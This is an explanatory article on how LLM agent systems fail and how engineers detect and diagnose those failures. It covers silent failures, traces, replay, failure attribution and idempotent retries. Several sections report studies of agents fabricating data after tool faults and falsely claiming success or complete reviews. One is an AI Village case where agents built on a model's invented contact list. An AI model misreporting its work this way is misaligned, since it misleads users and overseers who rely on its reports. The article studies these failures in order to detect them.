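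### Why similar models check each other poorly

The case for following the majority assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. Two agents built on the same model share its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so they tend to get the same facts wrong and misread the same phrases. If one agent misreads a returns policy, a reviewer built on the same model may well misread it the same way. Even different models share some training data and methods.

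Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity, in which agents influence one another during a discussion. Hiding the other agents' answers from a reviewer prevents conformity but does not remove a blind spot the reviewer already had.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one test with three wrong options per question, random choices would agree a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer model that is also accurate is less likely to disagree with the mistakes that remain.

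*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single one. Some of this overlap may come from badly written questions or especially tempting wrong options rather than from similarities between the models. Confidence is not a reliable way to spot errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models consistently gave some of the same wrong answers when asked repeatedly, although the sample was small and one comparison rested on only 12 shared errors.

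Mixing models may reduce the overlap but does not guarantee that one of them will object. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The invented list and the empty file were both component errors, but they misled the other agents because the file was in a shared folder.

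### Whether "emergent" is only a new name

A sceptic can object that emergent failures are just missing specifications. Once the shop adds a rule that no order may be refunded more than once, and makes the payment service enforce it, the next double refund will be an ordinary component error. Distributed-systems engineers have dealt with such problems for decades, as in the Hadoop case where three routine events together left too few copies of a file.

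Accident theorists also described failures like these before agent researchers did. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators don't foresee. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity of their own, which applies to reviewer agents too. His accidents usually begin with small failures that combine, so not all of them meet the strict definition used here, but *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites later work on accidents in which every component worked as designed.

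Much of this objection is right. Heng credits older research for many of the underlying results and found that conventional tools did as well as the proposed harness wherever they already controlled the relevant data. A shop can prevent double refunds with a rule in its payment service, without any new theory. The term is still useful as a warning to developers that passing every check isn't enough, because checks cover only the specifications that somebody has written.

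Nechepurenko and Shuvalov reply that agents break three assumptions of traditional coordination theory. Agents' outputs vary between runs, their messages are free text without a guaranteed format, and the meaning of those messages can drift as agents pass them on. The variation between runs is a difference of degree, since engineers have long had to cope with unpredictable timing. Developers can reduce the formatting problem by making agents fill in forms with fixed fields, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

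The drift in meaning is harder to trace to older causes. A form can require the grid agent to choose "stable" from a list, but it can't ensure that the announcement agent interprets the word the same way. Developers can define that word once they know it causes trouble, but they can't define every phrase in advance, because agents choose their wording, and often whom they ask, during the run. Reid and colleagues describe teams of agents whose shared interpretation of a task drifts from what the user meant, without any initial error or identifiable moment of decision. An engineer who searches the trajectory for the faulty step may find that each step was reasonable.

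## Opaque failures: errors that nobody is told about

An engineer searches a trajectory only after somebody notices that the run failed. Suppose the lamp agent tells the customer that her $80 is on its way, but the payment service never sent it. The harness records a normal ending, the customer assumes that her bank is slow, and nobody investigates for two weeks.

A failure can be opaque in three ways. People may not notice it, they may be unable to find the step that caused it (a problem known as failure attribution), or they may be unable to explain why the model produced that output, because the cause lies somewhere in billions of learned numbers. These problems don't always occur together. An engineer may know exactly which output sent money to a stranger but not why the model produced it, and a missing payment that nobody noticed may be easy to explain once somebody looks.

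Engineers can't diagnose a failure until they know about it. A failure is silent if its error signal never reaches a person or program that can act on it. The signal may still exist, for example as a line in a log that nobody reads.

### Gray failure

Cloud engineers knew about silent failures before LLM agents existed. They often design fault-tolerant systems on the assumption that a component either works or stops, so that a monitor can detect the stop and start a replacement. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud service in which monitors missed partly broken components. It defines gray failure as a state in which at least one application detects that the system is unhealthy while the system's own monitor classifies it as healthy.

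In one type of incident, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had severe network problems, for example because of a faulty driver. The monitor relied on heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is still running, but these reached it through a program on the same physical computer and never used the broken connection. The machines therefore looked healthy to the monitor, and no repair began until a customer complained.

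Automatic recovery can make a gray failure worse. A storage server at Azure was running out of space, but a bug hid this from the software that distributed data. The software kept sending data to the server, which crashed, restarted and crashed again. When Azure's failure detector removed the server, its load moved to the remaining servers, and more of them failed in the same way.

In the lamp shop, the harness corresponds to the observer and the customer to the application. A harness that checks only whether a run ended without an exception will count the run as a success even though the refund is missing. Huang and colleagues recommend replacing the single heartbeat with several measurements that come close to what applications experience. The shop could, for example, compare the refunds its agent has promised with the refunds its bank has paid.

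### How a model turns an error into an answer

In an ordinary gray failure, the user sees a slow page or missing data. A language model can hide these signs by turning an error message into fluent but false content. Wu (2026) calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" in *When Errors Become Narratives*.

Wu runs a personal assistant that uses language models for about 40 scheduled jobs. One nightly job looks for connections among some 290 notes and sends the user a digest. One digest contained a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis did not exist. It came about as follows:

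1. Text collected from the web contained a malformed character. The program that packed the notes into a request stopped at that character, which left the request incomplete.
2. The software that forwards requests to the model rejected it with error 400, the web's code for a bad request.
3. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel from which the next program read its data. A store meant for findings from the notes filled up with lines about "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
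4. A model received these lines with an instruction to find connections between subjects. It wrote an analysis that treated the error codes as evidence of trouble at a platform.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

No test failed and no alarm went off. Wu made several repairs, the most important of which was a single instruction that sent the log messages to a separate error channel.

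In another incident, the assistant stored a system alert in the chat history as if it were part of the conversation. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings.

Wu blames the system in such cases, arguing that the model only did what models do with the text they receive. This is partly right, since keeping error messages out of the data would have prevented the false crisis with any model. But a model could also have replied that its input was error messages, and some models do report a failure when a tool clearly signals one.

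### Eight weeks of silent failures

The false crisis is one of 22 incidents that Wu documented over eight weeks in the spring of 2026. All of them had a period in which the system was failing while its automated indicators showed no problem. Wu sorts them by how the error escaped notice:

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped operating step or misleading diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |
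| Error discarded or stripped of detail | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the operator as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program expected a fixed number of lines, and the model sometimes left one out |
| Fabrication | 4 | The Hugging Face crisis |
| Quirk of the operating system or another program | 1 | A chat app folded long messages at an undocumented length |

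The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour failure began when the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software reserved that name for a control file, and any text in the file caused the model to answer with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. Another program removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies.

In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access to it. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned the same empty result whether there was nothing to find or they had no permission to look.

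People found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks kept passing during most of the incidents. For months, 67 of the checks ran an empty command, so they could not fail.

Wu also reviewed whether the checks in place at the time could have caught the first 15 incidents. Those checks would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. For 13 of the 15, Wu judged that checks added afterwards covered at least half of the problem. Wu concludes that such checks are good at stopping known failures from returning but poor at predicting new ones.

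These figures come from one system. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build it, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Wu selected incidents because they were silent, which excluded faults that tests caught early and partly explains the tests' poor record. The sample also leaves out failures that were still undetected when the study ended, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

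There is even less evidence on fabrication. Only four of the 22 incidents were fabrications, and in one of those a simple script, not a model, produced the false content. Skipped steps and discarded errors, which are old problems, caused 13. Wu nevertheless calls fail-plausible behaviour the dominant type of failure in LLM agent systems. The incidents show that a model can turn an error into a false story, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

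### Why a success code does not show that a task was done

The refund for the working kettle went through because the request had a valid format and the payment service reported success, which on the web is usually a status code of 200. Neither check compares the order with what the customer wanted. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes this as output that has valid syntax but breaks business rules.

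Tools can also respond to a mistaken request without reporting an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. Eleven returned no error for at least one plausible mistake, for example by ignoring a filter with a misspelled name. If the shop's database ignored a misspelled date filter, an agent that asked for March's refunds could receive the whole year's. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records".

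Whether a tool signals its failure makes a large difference to how honestly a model responds. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, for facts that only a tool could supply, then had the tool return an unusable response. With a typical business prompt, the model was always honest when the response carried an error status. When the status was "ok" but the value had been replaced with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of its answers were dishonest. The study's definition of dishonesty includes inventing a value, presenting the useless one as real, and giving a false excuse.

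*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) injected faults into 2,100 runs by four agents that worked with real files and databases. When a tool returned truncated or degraded data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. In one, the agent added up half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Even when the tool explicitly denied permission, 15.3% of runs ended in a fabrication.

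The team concludes that the type of fault matters more than the model, and their figures support this, though the type of fault explained only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8%. The models also differed considerably. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs and a small Llama model in 25.9%.

Pressure from the user may explain some false answers after a visible error. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models respond to the user after a failed tool call. Without instructions about reporting failures, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. Among the three models in the original test, the rate was near zero for neutral requests but 85% when the user demanded a choice. The two groups of requests involved different tasks, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

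In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered copies of seven websites so that some pages returned a success code (status 200) without saving anything. Six agents failed 70% of the 504 runs with this alteration. Many of those runs would probably have failed anyway, because the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the unaltered sites. But the records also show the false code misleading agents. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the code and stopped without checking the order. It completed the same task on the normal site.

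### How often agents report success on tasks they failed

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false reports of success in τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Of 9,876 runs by eight families of models, 1,730 left the database in the wrong state. In 616 of those (36%), the agent claimed in its last message that it had completed the action. The share was 45% in the airline tasks, 47% in the retail tasks and 3% in the telecom tasks. Advani classified the messages by searching for phrases such as "has been processed", and human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample.

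A customer can't see which runs failed, so the more useful figure is how often a success message is false. Assuming every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 11% of the airline agents' claims and 12% of the retail agents' claims were false. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. The Qwen model reasoned at length before it answered, but it often argued that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

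In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may explain the low figure, since a false claim would be harder to sustain. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one of the three domains worked this way, and it contained only 15 false claims.

Newer models also misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks that required reviewing every file in a collection. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of the reports from those runs, 52.8% claimed that the review was complete and another 27.5% didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every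 file. The researchers chose large collections because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to all tasks.

The best evidence on ordinary work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026), which checked 435 reports from randomly sampled sessions between developers and coding agents. It found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Such a claim may be only a minor miscount in a report on work the agent really did, so 37% is not a failure rate. Some claims were more serious. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another called a new version "deployed and healthy" when the health check referred to the old version.

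*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers far more sessions (20,574), and Smyth and colleagues note that 22.58% of the problems it found were inaccurate self-reports. But the study counted only problems that developers objected to, so it can't measure false reports that developers believed.

A second model can read each run and judge whether the agent succeeded, but this worked badly in Advani's tests. The judges tended to mark runs as successful when the agent's closing message was confident. No judge scored above 0.65 at distinguishing false successes from real ones, where guessing scores 0.5. A simple statistical classifier scored 0.83. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%, although half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

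Those judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues got better results with GPT-6 Astra, giving it each report and the record of the work behind it. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the model caught 60% of them. When told to check each claim against the record, using a list of common kinds of misreporting, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The studies used different tasks, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer model. This kind of check also requires the harness to keep a record of what the agent did.

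## Observability: recording a run and finding the step that failed

Observability is how well an engineer can work out what happened inside a run from the records it leaves. The lamp shop has very little observability if its harness saves only "completed in 21 seconds", but if the harness saves every prompt, tool call and result, an engineer can find out why the customer never received her $80.

Monitoring is narrower than observability because it tracks only signals chosen in advance, such as the share of requests that end in an error, and raises an alarm when one crosses a limit. Imoh (2026) points out in *What Is AI Observability?* that monitoring dashboards may look healthy while an AI feature gives wrong answers, because all its requests completed. Detailed records let an engineer investigate a problem that nobody thought to set an alarm for.

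Interpretability, by contrast, is the study of the numbers inside a model while it computes. Records of a run can show that a model read "on hold" and wrote "on its way", but not how its computation led from one to the other.

### What a trace contains

A trace is the stored, time-ordered record of a run. It consists of spans, each of which covers one operation and has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. Spans can sit inside one another, so the span for the whole run contains one for each model call and tool call. In the invented case of the missing $80, the trace might look like this:

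| Span | Main contents | Tokens in | Tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Agent version 14, prompt version 9, 21 seconds | 8,660 | 200 |
| Model call 1 | Full prompt; output requests order lookup | 2,000 | 40 |
| Order lookup | Order 4417; timed out, then returned one lamp, $80 | | |
| Model call 2 | Full prompt; output requests refund | 2,120 | 50 |
| Refund | Order 4417, $80; returned "accepted, on hold for review" | | |
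| Model call 3 | Full prompt; output requests email | 2,210 | 80 |
| Email | "Your $80 is on its way"; sent | | |
| Model call 4 | Full prompt; closing message; stop reason: finished | 2,330 | 30 |

The refund span shows why the run failed. The payment service accepted the request but held the money, and the model then wrote an email that didn't mention the hold.

Other fields in the record can reveal different failures. The version numbers identify which version ran, since two may be running on the same day. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic kept old and new versions of its research agent running together during updates to avoid interrupting agents mid-job. The full prompt would show whether the harness had dropped part of the conversation. The stop reason shows whether an answer was finished or hit the limit on output length. The token counts give the cost, which is about three cents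 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Programs from different companies can read each other's traces only if they use the same names for these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for recording what software does, has drafted a set of names for generative AI traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes operations for invoking an agent, chatting with a model and executing a tool. It also has fields for the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature, the seed, the token counts and the stop reason.

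The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI aren't finished. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, found on 4 December that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means that field names can change.

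Numbers recorded under the same name also aren't always comparable. Providers often store the start of a prompt in a cache to reduce the work of processing it next time. Holloran notes that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes the cached ones, while Anthropic's leaves them out. A developer who copies both counts into one chart will make a heavily cached Anthropic call look as if it had almost no input. The convention is to record the total, with cached tokens listed separately.

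The span for a model call should cover all automatic retries, because otherwise a refused request followed by a success can look like one fast call. A span that covers them all may still not show how many attempts there were, so a developer who needs that number has to record each attempt as well.

### Privacy and storage

A trace that follows the conventions would not, by default, have explained the failure in the lamp case. The text of prompts and outputs, the standing instructions and the arguments of tool calls are optional, and Holloran reports that developers have to turn on the setting that captures them. The trace would show that the refund call took half a second and returned no error, but probably not that the money was on hold.

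The main reasons for this default are privacy and size. An older version of the standard, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, warns that users may type personal information that they don't want sent to a company that stores traces. Holloran adds that such a company probably controls access less strictly than the shop does for its own database. The shop could store the text separately under tighter control and put only a reference to it in the trace.

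The size of a full record becomes a problem because the harness resends the conversation with every model call. Suppose the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 500. After 100 calls, the last prompt has 51,500 tokens, but the 100 prompts together have about 2.7 million. Storing only what each step added would save most of that space, provided the harness also records where it shortened the conversation. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a single long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of which are irrelevant to any given failure.

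Some teams save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. Snowflake, a data company that is developing a product for storing traces, warns that this leaves gaps when engineers most need the data. If the lamp shop handles 1,000 requests a week and keeps 10% of its traces, it will keep an example of a fault that affects one run in 1,000 about once every ten weeks. Keeping every failed run and a sample of the rest would be better, but it works only for failures detected before the shop deletes the data.

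### Replaying a run

An engineer who has found a suspicious step will usually want to reproduce the failure. Rerunning the agent from the beginning may not reproduce it, because the model's output can vary between runs. Replay avoids this problem by using recorded results instead of new ones.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay system called SymTrace. During the original run, SymTrace saves every request to a model or tool, along with the response. To replay the run, it restarts the agents' ordinary software and intercepts each request. If the request matches the one on record, SymTrace returns the saved response; otherwise, it stops. It switches back to live models and tools at a step the engineer has chosen. The replay reproduces the earlier steps faithfully only if the harness is deterministic and the engineer has restored outside data, such as the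 shop's database, to its original state.

Researchers collected 536 failed runs in which three multi-agent frameworks attempted web tasks using one DeepSeek model at temperature zero. Running the task again from the start reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded run up to the suspected step, then running the agents live from there, raised this to 81%. The remaining variation comes mainly from the live steps.

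Replay also makes it easier to tell whether a change fixed a failure or the agent just happened to succeed on the next try. If an agent fails a request one time in three, a developer who changes a line of its instructions and tries once more will probably see a success whether or not the change helped. In these experiments, methods that restarted the whole task fixed at most 6.9% of the failures in up to three attempts. Replaying the earlier steps and giving the agent a specific correction at the step suspected of causing the failure fixed 20.2% in a single attempt.

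Whether a replay is faithful depends on its purpose. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes four things a replay can match: the printed output, the changes to a database, the verdict of an automatic checker, and the internal state that a later step needs. A replay can fail a strict text comparison even if it left the database in the same state as the original run. It can also pass the checker but lack something the next step needs.

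Recordings raise the same privacy problem as traces. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a replay tool for regression tests. The tool removes secrets and personal data before it saves anything but keeps the structure that the tests check. This makes the recording safer to share, but a model given the redacted prompt may respond differently than it did to the original.

### Changing one step and running the rest again

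Replay reproduces what happened but doesn't by itself show which step caused the failure. To test a step, an engineer can change it, let the agent continue and compare the results, which is called a counterfactual test. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the same model generate the chosen step again and runs the agent forward many times.

For the customer with two orders, whose refund went to the working kettle, the engineer could repeat the model's choice of order 100 times. If the agent refunds the kettle 95 times, the prompt makes this mistake likely, perhaps because it lacks an instruction to ask which order the customer means. If the agent refunds the kettle only five times, the original run was unlucky.

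One new run would not be enough to distinguish these cases. Estimating a failure rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 runs. Testing all four model calls in the lamp run would therefore take nearly 400 partial runs, and a job with 100 model calls would need almost 10,000. The tests also need simulated tools, because a real payment service would send the money again each time. Shah's system supports only simulated tools.

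The results can still mislead, because resampling an early step also resamples every later step. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated four-step run. The second step retrieves information, the fourth acts on it correctly 90% of the time, and the first and third have no influence on the outcome. Resampling from the first step onward also changes the retrieval, so the first step appears to matter exactly as much as the second.

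Shah deals with this by attributing the failure to the latest step at which a new draw still changes the failure rate by more than chance would explain, since the outcome is settled after that. Mahale instead reuses the original random numbers for all the later steps, so that they change only in response to the step under test. The two irrelevant steps then have exactly zero effect, but so does the retrieval in about one run in ten, because its direct effect on the result and its effect through the fourth step cancel out.

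The two methods selected different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Shah's always selected the fourth step, where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's usually selected the retrieval, which changed what the fourth step did. Mahale accepts that both answers are defensible.

Reusing random numbers is also difficult in practice, because the engineer needs both the saved seed and a server with batch-invariant computation. Resampling a step doesn't help if its output is always the same, as it is under greedy decoding on such a server. In that case, the engineer has to force a different action or edit the prompt.

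Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. Suppose the agent reads $80 as $8,000 and the payment service's refund limit is switched off. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the loss, so testing them separately makes each look fully responsible. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that introduces the mistakes in every possible order and averages how much each one adds to the chance of failure. With two mistakes, the whole increase comes from whichever is introduced second. Each is second in half the orders, so each gets half the blame. In a simulation with a known answer, Shah's tool assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two causes and almost nothing to an unrelated step.

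### The decisive step and how to search for it

Because counterfactual tests are expensive, most researchers studying failure attribution try to find the cause by reading the trace. They usually look for the decisive step, which Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, define as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would make the run succeed.

A language model that is given the trace and asked where the run went wrong can pick the wrong step, because later steps often look worse than the original mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover from an irrelevant page. A reader who looks for visible trouble will choose one of those failed recoveries instead of step 12.

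Dependency-guided search tries to avoid this by working out which steps relied on which. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, do so in four stages:

1. A model describes how the agents should have approached the task, based on the instructions, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer. It doesn't see the steps in between, because a run built on an early mistake can look perfectly consistent.
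2. It summarises the run at several levels of detail and marks the steps that depart from this expectation, contradict themselves or affect the outcome.
3. It labels the links between the marked steps. One step may build on another, repeat it, correct it or introduce a new error. If a step merely builds on an earlier mistake, the search moves back to that mistake. FALAT drops steps whose effects a later step corrected or never used.
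4. It takes up to three remaining candidates and checks whether correcting each would have produced the right answer, then looks again at the steps next to the one it has chosen.

DeFA, a system by Deng and colleagues, uses a similar method. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19, when the correct count was six. DeFA linked the three steps and compared each step's input with its output. The table at step 12 listed *Demon Slayer*, but the comparison at step 16 left it out, so DeFA identified step 16 as the decisive step. It does this from the trace alone, without running the agents again to see whether the correction works.

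*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a system that also turns the run into a graph. It then checks the run against a list of rules, such as that an action must match the purpose the agent has just stated, using a separate model call for each rule. Finally, it selects the violation whose later effects best explain the failure, even if other violations came before it.

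### Results on the Who&When benchmark

Researchers usually test these systems on Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and people marked the decisive step in each. An algorithm designed the teams in 126 of the runs, and people designed them in the other 58. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs average nine steps for the algorithm-designed teams and 29 for the human-designed ones. A random guess would be right about 11% of the time in a nine-step run and 3% in a 29-step run.

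The 2025 baselines prompted a model to find the error from the whole trace at once, to check one step at a time, or to repeatedly pick the half that contained the error. Shah puts their best step accuracy at about 14%. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues repeated these methods with GPT-4o, the best one found 22% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-generated runs and 14% in the hand-crafted ones. Their own system, SOAP, feeds the trace to a small open-weight model, scores each step from the model's internal numbers, and passes blame back to the earlier steps that the model drew on.

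| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, GPT-4o (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| FALAT, best results (Rafi and colleagues) | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP, best results (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| AgentScope (Bi and colleagues) | 25.4–77.8% | 22.4–34.5% |
| Direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% |
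| Direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0% | 39.3% |

DeFA is missing from the table because Deng and colleagues combined the results for the two groups. DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of all 184 runs, depending on the model. FALAT's two best results would average about 41% across all 184 runs, but the teams used different models.

Newer models explain some of the progress since 2025. With a direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 4.8 did about as well as most of the specialised systems. These percentages are based on only 63 and 28 runs, so one more correct answer on the 28 hand-crafted runs would add 3.6 points. The search method also matters. With GLM-5.2, DeFA reached 52.7%, compared with 17.9% for reading the whole trace at once and 31.5% for repeated halving.

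DeFA's advantage nearly disappears when a developer needs to find only the right part of the trace. DeFA came within three steps of the marked step in 69% to 72% of runs, while reading the whole trace at once did so in 61% to 73%. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because allowing three steps either side gives a seven-step window, which covers most of a nine-step run.

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) describes the benchmark's 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the error changed the outcome. On 300 of these, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step 80.3% of the time, and even reading the whole trace at once worked 69.7% of the time. Scores may be higher because inserted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. The original benchmark's labels may also be less reliable, since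 nobody verified them by correcting the marked step and running the agents again.

Imperfect attribution can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise an agent's written instructions, the agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the standard revision method.

### From a complete trace to a cause

These results suggest that a complete trace often isn't enough to identify the cause, partly because a failed run may have several possible causes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that correcting any one of several steps might rescue the same run, and that Who&When counts only the earliest. Bi and colleagues object that the benchmark tends to mark the first possible mistake, even though capable agents often correct early mistakes themselves. A developer might reasonably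 prefer to fix a later step, for example by adding a missing check before payment, because that would also stop other errors.

People disagree about the cause too. Luan and colleagues had three annotators with software backgrounds independently choose, for each run, the earliest step that a developer could act on. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of runs, and at least two agreed in 95.9%. A tool's step accuracy therefore partly measures how well it follows the annotators' conventions.

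Some failures, such as the double refund, have no mistaken step, and each agent's trace looks correct by itself. An engineer can see the problem only by comparing the two traces, which is easier if both record the order number in a searchable field.

The ambiguity may matter in law. Mahale notes that the European Union's AI Act has included a right to an explanation since August 2026, but that lawmakers postponed the record-keeping duties for many high-risk systems until December 2027. A company that names a responsible step should state whether it means the step where the outcome became inevitable or the one that would have changed the outcome had it gone differently.

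When an agent is asked what went wrong, the model generates its answer from the prompt, not from a stored record of how it computed the earlier output, so the answer may be unreliable. Research by Zheng and colleagues gives an indirect reason for caution, because it shows that what a model states can differ considerably from the information it contains. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the decisive step from a model's internal numbers. On algorithm-generated runs, a probe of the small model Qwen 7B was right 47.6% of the time, while the model's own stated answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probes had learned from labelled examples, and the models were diagnosing other agents' runs rather than their own.

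Engineers should therefore treat an agent's explanation as a hypothesis. If the agent says it refunded the kettle because the customer called it broken, an engineer can search the trace for that message. Even if the message is there, it may not have influenced the choice. To find out, the engineer can remove it from the prompt, rerun the step many times and see whether the agent still refunds the kettle.

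## Idempotent actions and safe retries

A complete trace can show that a refund request timed out without showing whether the customer got her money. Engineers call this an ambiguous outcome. Suppose the lamp agent requests an $80 refund, the payment service issues it, but the network drops the reply. The harness reports a timeout, the model repeats the call, and the customer receives $160.

Some payment services would reject the second refund because nothing is left of the original charge, but if the lamp was part of a larger order, the second refund could still go through. A rule against retrying would leave the customer without a refund if the network dropped the request rather than the reply. The harness gets the same timeout in both cases, so the safest approach is to make the action harmless to repeat.

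### What makes an action idempotent

An operation f is idempotent if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

An action is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the shop's accounts in the same state as doing it once. "Set the status of order 4417 to refunded" is idempotent, because the second request changes nothing. "Send $80" is not idempotent, because a customer who has received nothing so far will have received $80 after one request and $160 after two.

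The definition of idempotence covers an action's effect but not the reply. A second request to delete a file may return "not found", but the file is still gone. The definition also assumes that nothing else happens between the two requests. If a request sets an order's status to "refunded" and a clerk then changes it to "disputed", a delayed repeat of the request overwrites the clerk's change. A conditional write avoids this by changing the status only if it has a specified value, as in "set to refunded if the status is now delivered".

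### Delivery guarantees

No sender can guarantee exactly-once delivery over an unreliable network. A request can be lost if the sender never retries (at-most-once delivery) or repeated if the sender retries until it gets a reply (at-least-once delivery).

The receiver can still come close to exactly-once effects through deduplication, which means recognising repeated requests and ignoring them. To do this it has to store a record of past requests, but it usually deletes old records, so it will treat a repeat that arrives after the deletion as new.

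Many network libraries retry failed requests automatically, so an action can be repeated even though the model called the tool only once and never saw the first failure. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured the effect in a sandbox of six simulated services that logged every action they carried out. With faults injected, agents completed every required action exactly once in 72% of runs. That share fell to 50% when software between the agents and the tools automatically retried timeouts and server errors.

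### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise repeats. For the lamp refund, it works as follows:

1. The harness creates a key, such as "refund-return-61", and saves it.
2. It sends the payment service a request for $80 with this key.
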